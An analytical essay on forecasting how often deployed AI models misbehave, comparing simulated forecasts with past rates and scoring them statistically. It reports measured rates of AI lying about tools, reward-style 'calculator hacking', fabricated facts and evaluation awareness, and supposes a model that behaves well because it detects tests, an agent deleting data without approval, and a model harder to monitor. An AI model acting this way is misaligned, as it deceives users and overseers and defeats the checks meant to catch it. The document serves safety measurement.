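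The developer needs to justify its 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems that proved safe after passing similar checks, which is itself a base rate, and then allowing for doubts about the data. They also point out that a simple safety system without machine learning is easier to verify. For an AI agent, this might be a short program that blocks every command to delete files. A developer that relied on the model's training alone would find it much harder to defend 90% confidence in a rate below 1 in a million.

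If the assessor believes that the failure rate cannot be below 1 in a billion, a single failure in the 100,000 trials lowers the worst-case confidence from 96% to about 0.2%. After a failure, the least favourable assumption is that a good system would almost never fail, which makes the failure strong evidence that the system is not a good one.

The worst case also depends on what the developer wants to know. To calculate expected harm, it needs the highest average rate consistent with its belief. Before testing, this rate is about 10%, because the harm could occur in every trial if the 90% belief is wrong. After 100,000 clean trials, it is about 1.4 per million, by a formula that Zhao and colleagues quote from earlier work. They warn that using the worst case for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic.

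If the developer is certain that a new model is no worse than the old one, it can count the old model's clean trials in full. If it is only 95% confident, the 96% in the example falls to 90% before any tests of the new model, and if it is 80% confident, to 73%. Given how much some rates of misbehaviour changed between OpenAI's models, certainty would rarely be reasonable.

The trials may also not be independent. A developer might unknowingly test the same few situations many times, or the model might detect that every trial is a test and behave well throughout. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if the assessor allows even a small chance of positive correlation between tests, worst-case confidence rises as tests without failures accumulate, then falls towards zero. It falls because flawed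 tests eventually become a more plausible explanation for a very long run without failures than a low failure rate.

As a simplified example, suppose 1 of the 10 percentage points of doubt is assigned to the possibility that the rate is just above 1 in 100,000 and every trial gives the same result. Worst-case confidence is then 95% after 100,000 clean trials, 97% after a million and 0.4% after ten million. Confidence finally drops so sharply because ten million clean trials would be very unlikely even at the "good" rate of 1 in a million. Preliminary results from Salako and Zhao suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor has reason to think the system may have no faults.

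### Event chains, near misses and expert judgement

Counting a more frequent precursor, as suggested earlier for serious incidents, also works for a longer chain of events. The developer estimates the probability of each event given that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies these probabilities.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this principle to measure how often a prompt makes a model produce a very long response. They began with artificial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning, and found that a tenth led to responses of at least 878 tokens (words or parts of words). They then varied those prompts, keeping only versions that still passed 878 tokens, and a tenth of the new set reached 1,719. One more round raised the threshold to 8,118, and about a third of the last set reached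 20,000. The estimated chance that one of the original kind of prompts leads to a response that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The method took 3,700 trials. Direct sampling would have found about one such response in the same number.

In that study, every step was a longer response from the same model. The steps that lead to real harm usually involve people and other software, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence for each step. Suppose a coding agent could permanently destroy a customer's data. The figures below are invented.

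| Event | Evidence | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to delete data without approval | 20 near misses in 1 million tasks | 20 per million | 12 to 31 per million |
| Access controls fail to block the attempt | 5 failures in 100 tests | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| Customer has no usable backup | Three experts' estimates | 10% | 1% to 25% |

Multiplying the estimates gives 1 loss in 10 million tasks, or 10 losses a year at 100 million tasks a year. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a loss to show directly that the rate was below that level.

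The single figure greatly understates the uncertainty. The chain gives 0.2 losses a year if every estimate is at the low end of its range, and 88 if every estimate is at the high end. If the errors are unrelated, they are unlikely to all go in the same direction, so a range of roughly 0.7 to 37 is more reasonable.

The events may also depend on one another. Customers who configure access controls badly may neglect their backups too. If half of them have no usable backup, instead of the 10% assumed for customers in general, the estimate rises from 10 losses a year to 50. The chain also covers only one route to the harm. An attacker who takes control of the agent might destroy the data and the backups together, and the developer would have to add the probability of that route.

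Near misses can become less frequent without the risk falling. If new training halves the number of deletion attempts but the remaining ones are twice as likely to get past the access controls, the rate of data loss stays the same. Zhao and colleagues warn against a similar inference about self-driving cars. The trend in how often human drivers take over helps companies plan, but extrapolating it is not a sound basis for a safety claim. An AI developer should therefore keep testing the access controls as the model changes, instead of assuming that a fixed share of attempts will succeed.

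Experts can estimate a step that has no data. In the example, suppose the three experts put the chance of having no usable backup at 1%, 4% and 25%. Their arithmetic mean is 10%, but the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer, is 4.6% and would cut the predicted losses by more than half. For an expected-cost calculation, the arithmetic mean is the right choice if the developer considers each expert equally likely to be correct. The developer could also ask why the estimates differ so much. The expert who said 25% may know about backups that fail when customers try to restore them, which the developer could check.

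Experts usually have more experience of the individual steps leading to a harm than of the harm itself. The developer can ask them to write down their estimates and reasons before they hear one another's, and can include some questions with known answers to check their accuracy. But multiplying several guesses does not make them more reliable. If experts estimate every step, the chain is mainly useful for identifying which guess matters most and could be replaced with a measurement.

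### When to use a range

A single figure is reasonable if plausible changes to the assumptions hardly affect it. None of these methods justifies a single figure if the estimate depends mainly on something the developer has not observed, such as a kind of query missing from its tests, the shape of the tail far beyond the tested range, the track record behind a prior belief, or a crucial step that an expert had to guess at.

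The choice of prompts can make a measured rate misleading. Eshra and colleagues found that the chance of an extremely long response from an Nvidia model was 54.5% with one set of artificial prompts and 0.9% with another. They describe such figures as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Averaging the two would not give the deployment rate, which could lie outside the range between them.

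The developer can build a range by recalculating the estimate under each assumption consistent with the evidence, and stating which assumptions produce the lowest and highest figures. In the data-loss example, it might report 0.7 to 37 losses a year if the steps are independent, and a central estimate of 50 if customers with weak access controls also tend to lack backups. Sometimes the evidence gives no upper limit, as when attackers can keep adapting their methods to the new model. The developer should then report the upper end as unknown, because readers would assume that a number had been measured.

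## Testing whether the forecast beats the base rate

A developer with both a base rate and a forecast can check how well each would have predicted earlier releases. It records both numbers before it knows the outcome, then scores them against the same events. OpenAI has published one such test, for GPT-5.4, and the result varies considerably with which behaviours one counts and how.

### Fixing the terms in advance

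For each behaviour, the developer should record the forecast and the base rate it would otherwise have used. It should also fix the list of behaviours, the graders, the period for counting outcomes, the scoring rule and the statistical test, because any choice it leaves until later can bias the result. For example, a developer that chose its reference class for hateful content after GPT-5.4's release would already know which choice made the forecast look better.

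The developer also has to score both predictions against the same outcomes, counted by the same graders in the same conversations. An unusual two weeks of traffic then affects both scores, and much of its effect cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered these choices before looking at any GPT-5.4 outcomes. However, they revised the forecasts after launch and corrected some inputs after seeing the results. The figures below are the corrected ones.

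### Two ways to score a prediction

Multiplicative error is easy to read, but OpenAI's team used a different score for its formal test, the binomial negative log-likelihood (NLL). If a behaviour occurs K times in N turns and the predicted rate is p, then

NLL = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)].

Apart from a constant that is the same for every prediction, this is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed outcome under that prediction, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model lies about its tools 207 times in 100,000 turns, which is GPT-5.4's rate to the nearest whole number. The forecast of 198.2 scores 1,486.3, and the old rate of 65.0 scores 1,584.0. The individual scores mean little, but the difference of about 98 is a large advantage for the forecast.

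Unlike multiplicative error, NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks a rate is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per 100,000 (invented figures). The expected rate is 50, which is both the number an expected-cost calculation needs and the prediction with the best expected NLL. But the prediction with the best expected multiplicative error is 30, which is wrong by 3× in either case, while 50 is wrong by 5× or 1.8×, an average of 3.4×. If the break-even rate were 40, a forecaster minimising multiplicative error would report 30, and the developer would leave users unprotected even though the expected rate justified protecting them.

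The two scores also weight behaviours differently. Predicting 1 when the rate is 3 and predicting 100 when it is 300 are both 3× errors, but the second adds about a hundred times as much to the NLL. Williams and colleagues say they care more about large ratios than absolute differences, so they report most of their results as multiples, but they used NLL for the test because it matches how they sampled the outcomes. A developer that wants to minimise total harm has more reason to follow the NLL, unless its rare behaviours do much more harm per incident.

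### The result for GPT-5.4

The forecast had a lower NLL than the previous-rate baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average over all 20 was slightly worse, by 3.2 per 100,000 turns. The table lists the eight behaviours with the largest differences. A positive difference means the forecast did worse. The errors are calculated.

| Behaviour | Error of old rate | Error of forecast | NLL difference per 100,000 turns |
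|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 1.2× | 2.5× | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 3.2× | 20.7× | +57.0 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 1.0× | 1.4× | +13.8 |
| Harassment | 1.1× | 1.7× | +7.6 |
| Claims of real-world experience | 1.4× | 2.2× | +6.4 |
| Hate | 2.2× | 1.6× | −6.0 |
| Confirmation hacking | 2.6× | 1.3× | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 3.2× | 1.0× | −97.4 |
| Other 12 combined | | | −6.2 |

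Calculator hacking had by far the largest multiplicative error, but the forecast for fabricated facts raised the average error more because that behaviour is about nine times as common. Counting wins hides such differences in the size of errors. For example, the forecast's 11 wins include violence, where it was practically the same as the old rate.

To check whether the average difference could be due to chance, the team used a sign-flip test. If neither method is better, each behaviour's difference could as easily have gone the other way. The team therefore recalculated the average for every combination of plus and minus signs on the 20 differences, just over a million in all. In 66% of them, the average was at least as favourable to the forecast as the real one (p = 0.66), so the test provides no evidence that the forecast is more accurate. The result was also not significant for the forecasts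 registered before release (p = 0.64) or for the revised set before the corrections (p = 0.20).

About a third of the combinations would have favoured the old rate at least as strongly, so this is not evidence that the old rate is better. The test also had little chance of detecting a real advantage. Three of the 20 behaviours account for most of the total, so with differences of these sizes, the forecast could have reached the usual 5% level only by beating the old rate on all three and, on balance, on the other 17. Excluding one behaviour, fabricated facts, would have put the forecast ahead on average.

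### Selecting cases by their outcome

Williams and colleagues found that the forecast did better on behaviours whose rates had changed more. For the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast had a smaller multiplicative error than the base rate in 8. For the other 9, it had a smaller error in only 3. OpenAI emphasises the first group. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a roughly fixed bias, which matters most when the true rate hardly changes.

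Nobody knows at release which behaviours belong to that group. The split also disadvantages the old rate, because it selects the behaviours for which that rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

A forecast with no information about the new model can produce the same pattern. On the published figures, multiplying every old rate by 1.5 would have given a smaller error than the old rate for 7 of the 11 behaviours that changed a lot and for 1 of the other 9. It would have done so well on the 11 because most of the large changes were rises, and dividing by 1.5 would have beaten the old rate for only 4 of them. But either rule would have seemed better at predicting large changes than small ones. The fact that OpenAI's forecasts beat the old rate for 8 of the 11 is therefore much weaker evidence than it first appears.

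*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if people check predictions only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. In its simulation, one forecaster makes the best possible prediction in every case, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to that prediction every time. Over all cases, the first forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the first forecaster's average error is 1.35 and the extremist's is 1.16, so the extremist appears to be the better forecaster.

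An AI company can make this mistake in its incident reviews. If managers review forecasts only after something goes wrong, the engineer who warns about every release will have the best record. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting predictions into groups by outcome biases the evaluation even if the evaluator discards none of them.

### Selecting cases by the forecast

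Lerch and colleagues point out that sorting by the forecast avoids the problem. It is also more useful, because a developer has the forecast before release and has to decide how far to trust it when it differs greatly from the old rate.

Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 rate | Smaller error |
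|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Old rate |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Forecast |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
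| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |

The forecast beats the base rate on 4 of the 8 behaviours for which it predicted a change of at least 1.5×, and on 7 of the 12 for which it predicted a smaller change, so the advantage on large changes has disappeared. Changing the cutoff makes little difference. The forecast wins on 7 of 12 behaviours with a cutoff of 1.25× and on 2 of 5 with a cutoff of 2×. Extremism falls just short of the 1.5× cutoff on the rounded figures, and including it would make the score 5 of 9.

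Seven of the eight forecasts predicted large falls, but three of those behaviours became more common. A fourth, claims of real-world experience, fell by much less than predicted. The eighth forecast, a large rise in lying about tools, was almost exactly right, but one case is little evidence of how reliable such warnings are in general. The three falls that turned out to be rises are more worrying, because a developer acting on those forecasts would have removed protection against behaviours that were becoming more common.

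### The comparison with hard prompts

The forecast was more accurate than rates converted from hard-prompt scores for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047, not confirmatory). The hard-prompt estimates were easier to beat than the old rate, so this result doesn't make up for the forecast's failure to beat the old rate.

In the published scores for the nine behaviours, the forecast's total NLL per 100,000 turns was 54.9 better than the hard-prompt estimates' but only 2.8 better than the old rate's. The hard-prompt estimates were therefore about 52 worse than assuming that the rates would not change. A developer that already estimates rates with hard prompts has a reason to switch to simulation, but it could have got most of the improvement by using the old rate.

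The forecast beat the old rate for seven of these nine behaviours, and the result is the same if the base rate is the mean of the three earlier models. The weak overall result comes largely from deception and tool use, where the forecast won for four of nine behaviours. One possible reason is that flaws in the simulated environment, which the team blames for most of its largest errors, matter more when a model uses tools. But this pattern was noticed afterwards, and it would be more convincing if OpenAI registered it as a hypothesis for a later release.

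Simulation did best at predicting the direction of change. It was right for 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content, while hard prompts were right for 7. These cases were again selected by outcome, but here that does not automatically penalise either method. Without the three ties on extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10. The previous-rate baseline can't be included in this comparison because it never predicts a change.

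For some decisions, it is enough to know whether the rate will rise or fall. If GPT-5.2's rate of some behaviour was just below the break-even rate, a reliable prediction that the rate will rise is a reason to protect users, even if nobody knows by how much. When the old rate is far from the break-even rate, the developer also needs to know the size of the change.

### Scoring the decisions

A developer can also score each estimate by the loss that would have resulted from acting on it. The calculation is simpler if we assume that every incident does the same harm and that a protective measure prevents all incidents of one behaviour, because losses can then be counted in incidents. With a break-even rate of 20, protection counts as a loss of 20 incidents per 100,000 turns, while doing nothing counts as a loss of however many incidents occur.

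The excess cost of an estimate is the cost of the choice it leads to minus the cost of the best choice. For hateful content, the old rate of 17.9 is below 20, the cost of protection, so a developer using it would do nothing and have 39.0 incidents. The excess cost is 19.0. The forecast of 25.1 leads to protection, which was the best choice, so its excess cost is zero.

The table shows the total excess loss across all 20 behaviours at each of six break-even rates. All the losses are calculated, and are given in incidents per 100,000 turns.

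| Break-even rate | Excess cost with forecast | Excess cost with old rate | Better estimate | Behaviour contributing most to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.2 | 11.8 | Old rate | Calculator hacking |
| 20 | 44.2 | 52.8 | Forecast | Hate |
| 30 | 20.8 | 28.7 | Forecast | Confirmation hacking |
| 50 | 13.4 | 0.0 | Old rate | Harassment |
| 100 | 10.2 | 117.0 | Forecast | Lying about tools |
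| 200 | 129.1 | 6.8 | Old rate | Fabricated facts |

The forecast and the old rate each do better at three of the six break-even rates, and one behaviour usually decides the result. A small change in the break-even rate can reverse it. At 120, the forecast leads to no mistakes, and the old rate has an excess cost of 86.8. At 130, the forecast's excess cost is 192.3, because its estimate of 127.2 for fabricated facts is now below the break-even rate and no longer leads to protection. The old rate's excess cost is 76.8.

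*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) recommends plotting this kind of cost at every threshold, in what it calls a Murphy diagram. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast is at least as good whatever the user's costs. Here the curves cross at least four times between thresholds of 10 and 200, so neither estimate is better for everyone.

For rare events, the difference in NLL is almost exactly the sum of the diagram's differences in excess cost over all thresholds, with each doubling of the threshold weighted equally. OpenAI's average result therefore applies to a developer whose break-even rate could be almost anything. A developer that knows its break-even rate should give more weight to the cost at that rate, and should fix the rate before seeing the scores.

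A developer that cares mainly about a range of rates, such as those above 100, can add up the losses over only that range. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops scores of this type. These scores include every case but give more weight to the range of interest, which avoids the bias of discarding cases with ordinary outcomes.

The assumption of equal harm is clearly false for these behaviours. A needless request for confirmation wastes a user's time, while encouraging self-harm could contribute to a death. OpenAI's list also includes evaluation awareness, which does no harm in itself but accounts for 7.8 of the old rate's excess loss of 11.8 at the lowest break-even rate. In practice, a developer would set a separate break-even rate for each behaviour and convert the results to a common unit before adding them.

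### Why one release cannot settle it

The 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts share a model, a simulation and a two-week period of use, so their errors are probably related. The sign-flip test assumes that the direction of each difference is independent of the others, so even its modest conclusion may rest on less evidence than 20 independent cases would provide.

The retrospective figures for earlier models show how much the result can vary. Across nine kinds of disallowed content, this is how often the forecast had a smaller multiplicative error than the old rate (calculated):

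| Release | Wins for forecast | Wins for forecast when it differed from old rate by at least 1.5× |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 1 of 2 |

A developer might have abandoned base rates after testing the method only on GPT-5.1, or simulation after testing it only on GPT-5.2. The combined score of 18 of 27 favours the forecast, but the cases come from only three releases, and the team made two-thirds of the forecasts after it could have known the outcomes.

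The safer approach is to treat each release as one observation, averaging the score differences within it and recording which method won. Even if the forecast won every time, the developer would need five releases before a simple test could rule out luck at the 5% level, since a fair coin has about a 3% chance of giving five wins in a row. If the forecast were better in nine releases out of ten, eight releases would give about an 80% chance of showing it. If it were better in only two out of three, the same chance would require about fifty releases, which would take most of a decade at OpenAI's recent pace.

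A test that used the size of each difference could be quicker, unless a few extreme errors dominated it. Several companies could also combine their records if they agreed on how to score them.

### What a longer record needs

The measurements have to stay comparable from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 56 of every 100,000 turns would violate the company's harassment policy, using a method it described as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast 8.6, but it also predicted that disallowed content overall would be about as common as with GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 probably comes from changes in measurement. OpenAI has said that such changes prevented it from fairly checking the GPT-5.5 forecasts, so the record is missing what could have been its second observation.

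The record should also include what happened to alarming forecasts. If a developer holds back every model with a high forecast risk, those forecasts can't be scored, and the scored cases will consist mostly of reassuring ones. If engineers fix the fault before release, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. The developer can avoid this by making a new forecast for the repaired model and scoring that one. Forecasts for held models are harder to score, though releasing a held model to a small group of users would sometimes provide an outcome.

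The developer should define any subgroup it cares about by something it knows before release. Reasonable choices include behaviours that involve tools, behaviours affected by a new training method, and forecasts that differ from the old rate by a stated factor. It can then check whether an advantage in one of these groups persists at the next release.

People will want to check the record after every release, but an ordinary 95% interval allows for only one look. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops when the result seems convincing will declare a winner too often. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) addresses this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals for the average score difference that remain valid however often someone checks and whenever they decide to stop. Its main example compares probabilities for 25,165 baseball games from the website FiveThirtyEight and Las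 Vegas bookmakers, and finds that the bookmakers did better on average. An AI developer with only a few releases a year should expect to make many release decisions before its intervals exclude zero.

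## Combining the forecast with the base rate

Neither the forecast nor the old rate was reliably more accurate in OpenAI's test, so a developer has reason to use both. It can average them, or it can adjust the old rate by the simulation's predicted change.

### Averaging on a log scale

Errors in these rates are mostly multiplicative, so it makes sense to average the logarithms of the two estimates. If b is the base rate, f is the forecast and w is the weight on the forecast, between 0 and 1, then

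combined rate = f^w × b^(1 − w).

With equal weights, the combined rate is √(f × b), where f is the forecast and b is the old rate. For claims of real-world experience, the old rate was 49.0 per 100,000 turns and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 15.4, so the combined rate was 27.5. The actual rate was 34.5, so the combined rate was off by a factor of 1.26, compared with 1.42 for the old rate and 2.24 for the forecast.

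An average can be more accurate than both estimates only if one is too high and the other too low. That happened for 3 of the 20 GPT-5.4 behaviours, and this behaviour is the only one of the three where an equally weighted average was more accurate than both. For the other 17, the average's accuracy was between that of the two estimates.

Averaging therefore mainly protects against large errors. It would have reduced the forecast's error for calculator hacking from 20.7× to 8.1×, but increased it from 1.04× to 1.82× for lying about tools, where the forecast was almost exactly right.

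Taking the log average means treating both numbers as imprecise measurements of the same rate. Sometimes a developer instead believes that one number is right and the other wrong, for example because a new training method either changed how the model reports on its tools or had no effect. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected rate is the arithmetic mean of the two numbers. For lying about tools, the arithmetic mean is 131.6 and the log average is 113.5, so a developer with a break-even rate of 120 would make a different decision depending on which it used.

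### Weights from past errors

A developer with a record of earlier releases can give more weight to the estimate that has been more accurate. If the two estimates' errors are unrelated and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight on the forecast is

w = s_b² / (s_b² + s_f²),

where s_b² and s_f² are the average squared log errors of the base rate and the forecast. If the base rate's figure is twice the forecast's, the forecast gets a weight of two-thirds.

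Williams and colleagues' retrospective forecasts of nine kinds of disallowed content for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 imply roughly that weight. Applying it to GPT-5.4 gives an estimate of 22.4 for hateful content. The geometric mean error across the nine kinds is 1.53×.

But the weight is very unstable. It would be 0.89 using GPT-5.1 alone and 0.26 using GPT-5.2 alone. For both releases together it is 0.67, but it falls to 0.44 without extremism, which was so rare under GPT-5 that the old rate was off by a factor of about 20. With such a short record, a developer would do better to start from equal weights and move only part of the way towards the calculated ones. If both estimates tend to miss in the same direction, the more accurate one should get more weight than the formula gives it.

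### Applying the simulated change to the old rate

A simulation may get the level of a behaviour wrong but still be right about how much it will change. The ratio-adjusted estimate uses only the change:

ratio-adjusted estimate = old model's observed rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate).

If the simulation produces only 80% of the real rate for both models, dividing one simulated rate by the other cancels that error. For hateful content, GPT-5.2's observed rate was 17.8, and the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, so the estimate is 17.8 × 25.1/14.3 = 31.2. The actual rate was 39.0. The estimate was off by a factor of 1.25, compared with 1.55 for the forecast alone and 2.19 for the old rate alone.

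This calculation depends on what the 14.3 measures, which Williams and colleagues do not state. It is almost certainly the rate from replaying GPT-5.2's own conversations with GPT-5.2. It is not their forecast for GPT-5.2, which was 27.6. The figures for GPT-5.1, the preceding release, support the replay reading. Williams and colleagues show only two simulations of GPT-5.1, one using GPT-5's conversations and one using its own. The first gave a rate of 20.2 for hateful content, so the 37.9 they list as GPT-5.1's starting point must come from the second. On this reading, the 14.3 and the 25.1 come from the same conversations and differ only in the model used.

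The table gives the calculation for all nine behaviours, in incidents per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.2 simulated | GPT-5.4 simulated (forecast) | Ratio-adjusted estimate | GPT-5.4 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 14.3 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
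| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 26.2 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 100.3 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 |

The typical error is about 1.39× for the ratio-adjusted estimate, 1.48× for the forecast and 1.65× for the old rate. These figures were calculated after the outcomes were known, and Williams and colleagues do not report them. The adjustment made four forecasts more accurate and four less accurate, and left the one for extremism unchanged. Most of the gain comes from harassment. When harassment is excluded, the typical error is 1.42× for the adjusted estimate and 1.45× for the forecast.

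The same calculation for earlier releases gives these typical errors for the nine behaviours:

| Release | Old rate | Forecast | Equal-weight log average | Ratio-adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.40× | 1.43× | 1.77× | 1.77× |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.49× | 2.11× | 1.71× | 1.86× |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.65× | 1.48× | 1.56× | 1.39× |
| All three | 1.81× | 1.64× | 1.68× | 1.66× |

The old rate was the least accurate choice at two releases and the forecast at one, so neither combination ever was. Over all three releases, however, the combinations were no more accurate than the forecast alone. Leaving out extremism reverses the order, with typical errors of 1.49× for the ratio-adjusted estimate, 1.54× for the old rate and 1.60× for the forecast. On this evidence, combining the estimates limits the error from relying on the wrong one but may not improve accuracy on average.

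### When the bias does not cancel

The adjustment works only if the simulation is wrong by about the same factor for both models. For harassment, replaying each model's own conversations gave 86% of the observed rate for GPT-5, 49% for GPT-5.1 and 67% for GPT-5.2. The adjustment also cannot correct for a change in what users ask, because both simulations use the old model's conversations.

Another problem is that the estimate depends on three small counts. For self-harm, the simulated rate fell from 7.3 for GPT-5.1 to 1.3 for GPT-5.2, and the 1.3 probably represents only two or three bad replies. The ratio-adjusted estimate was 1.0, but the outcome was 5.0.

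A grader that detects less misbehaviour in the new model also biases the ratio. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Halving Sol's observed rate to forecast Astra's could underestimate how often Astra misbehaves, because OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's bad actions and 40% of Astra's (invented figures), the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often.

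### How uncertainty raises the expected count

When a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, the expected count is higher than the forecast. For example, if the forecast is 100 incidents and the true number is equally likely to be 50 or 200, the expected count is 125, because the high outcome is 100 above the forecast and the low one is only 50 below it.

If the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, then

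expected rate = forecast × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the log errors. Half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre. The median error of 1.5× that OpenAI reports therefore implies that σ is ln(1.5)/0.674, or 0.60, and the expected rate is about 20% above the forecast. With a median error of 2×, it would be 70% above.

This can change a decision. In the earlier web search example, the break-even rate was 100 lies about tools per 100,000 turns. A developer relying on its forecast of 90 would leave search on, but the expected rate is about 108, so switching it off is the better choice.

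An increase of 20% is probably too small, because OpenAI's largest errors are much bigger than a lognormal curve would predict. With σ at 0.60, an error as large as the one for calculator hacking should occur about once in two million forecasts, but OpenAI had one among 60. If the developer allowed a 5% chance that the true rate is ten times the forecast (an invented figure) and used the lognormal curve for the rest, the expected rate would be 64% above the forecast.

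The developer should make this correction only to a middle estimate. A forecaster who already reports the expected rate has included it.

### Deciding from a range

The estimate of 31.2 for hateful content is also uncertain because of chance. If each simulation used about 200,000 replies, the estimate depends on roughly 36 observed incidents and on simulated counts of roughly 28 and 50. If these counts are independent, the standard error of the estimate's logarithm is √(1/36 + 1/28 + 1/50), or 0.29, which gives a 95% range of about 18 to 55. The forecast alone has a narrower range of 19 to 33, but that range ignores the simulation's bias, and the actual outcome of 39.0 was outside it.

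A developer can act on a range of rates if the same choice is better at every rate in the range. Here, the developer should protect users if its break-even rate is 10 and release without protection if it is 60. If the break-even rate is 30, the developer can't decide from the range alone.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to donated kidneys. The organisations that place these kidneys normally offer each one to patients in waiting-list order, but they can bypass the list if they think the kidney would deteriorate before anyone accepted it. The system uses two models to estimate the probability that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Each model recommends an action only if its whole 99% confidence interval is on one side of a threshold, which depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would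 be. If neither model recommends anything, or they disagree, the system defers the case for further review. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it recommended an action for 93.5% and deferred the rest. An AI developer should expect to defer more often, because it will have fewer past cases than the tens of thousands that Pollack and colleagues used to calculate their intervals.

If the estimated range for the incident rate includes the break-even rate, the developer can gather more evidence. Suppose the range is 18 to 55 incidents per 100,000 turns, the break-even rate is 30, each incident does $40 of harm, and the model will produce ten million turns. If the developer protects users and the true rate is 18, it spends $48,000 more on protection than the harm it prevents. If it does not protect them and the true rate is 55, the harm exceeds the cost of protection by $100,000. A developer that would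 otherwise protect users should therefore pay at most $48,000 for more evidence, provided it trusts the range.

When there is no time for more evidence, the developer needs a precautionary rule stated in advance. One such rule is to choose the action whose worst possible mistake is smaller, which here means protecting users. When losses are proportional to the rate, this means protecting them whenever the midpoint of the range, here 36.5, is above the break-even rate. The top of the range strongly affects the result, so the developer also has to fix in advance how it will calculate the range.

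OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a less definite rule. The company used its simulated rates mainly to look for worrying increases, and would have investigated further if the most safety-relevant behaviours had become substantially worse. The card gives no threshold for investigating, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI followed the rule.

### When to discard the base rate

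A developer should give the base rate no weight if it has good reason to think the past cases are no longer comparable. A coding agent's record of deleting files is weak evidence about its successor if the successor can also delete cloud databases. A rate measured among professional programmers may not hold once schoolchildren can use the product.

A new kind of harm has no useful base rate, and the ratio adjustment does not fix this because it multiplies the old rate. GPT-5 produced extremist content 0.1 times per 100,000 turns, and the simulated rate rose from 0.7 for GPT-5 to 1.3 for GPT-5.1. The ratio-adjusted estimate for GPT-5.1 is therefore about 0.2, while the forecast alone was 1.3, much closer to the actual rate of 2.0.

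New tools can also make the forecast unusable. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to simulate recent models. Multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work as for the rest, which they attribute to the small number of such tasks in the old chats. A developer that adds a major tool may have the same problem with last month's conversations. It would then have to discard both estimates and treat the upper end of its range as unknown.

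### When to discard the forecast

A forecast should get no weight if the simulation cannot reproduce the old model's known rates. The harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 would have failed this check. The ratio adjustment can make such a forecast usable if the simulation has been wrong by a similar factor at several releases. For harassment, that factor varied so much that the adjustment justifies only a wide range.

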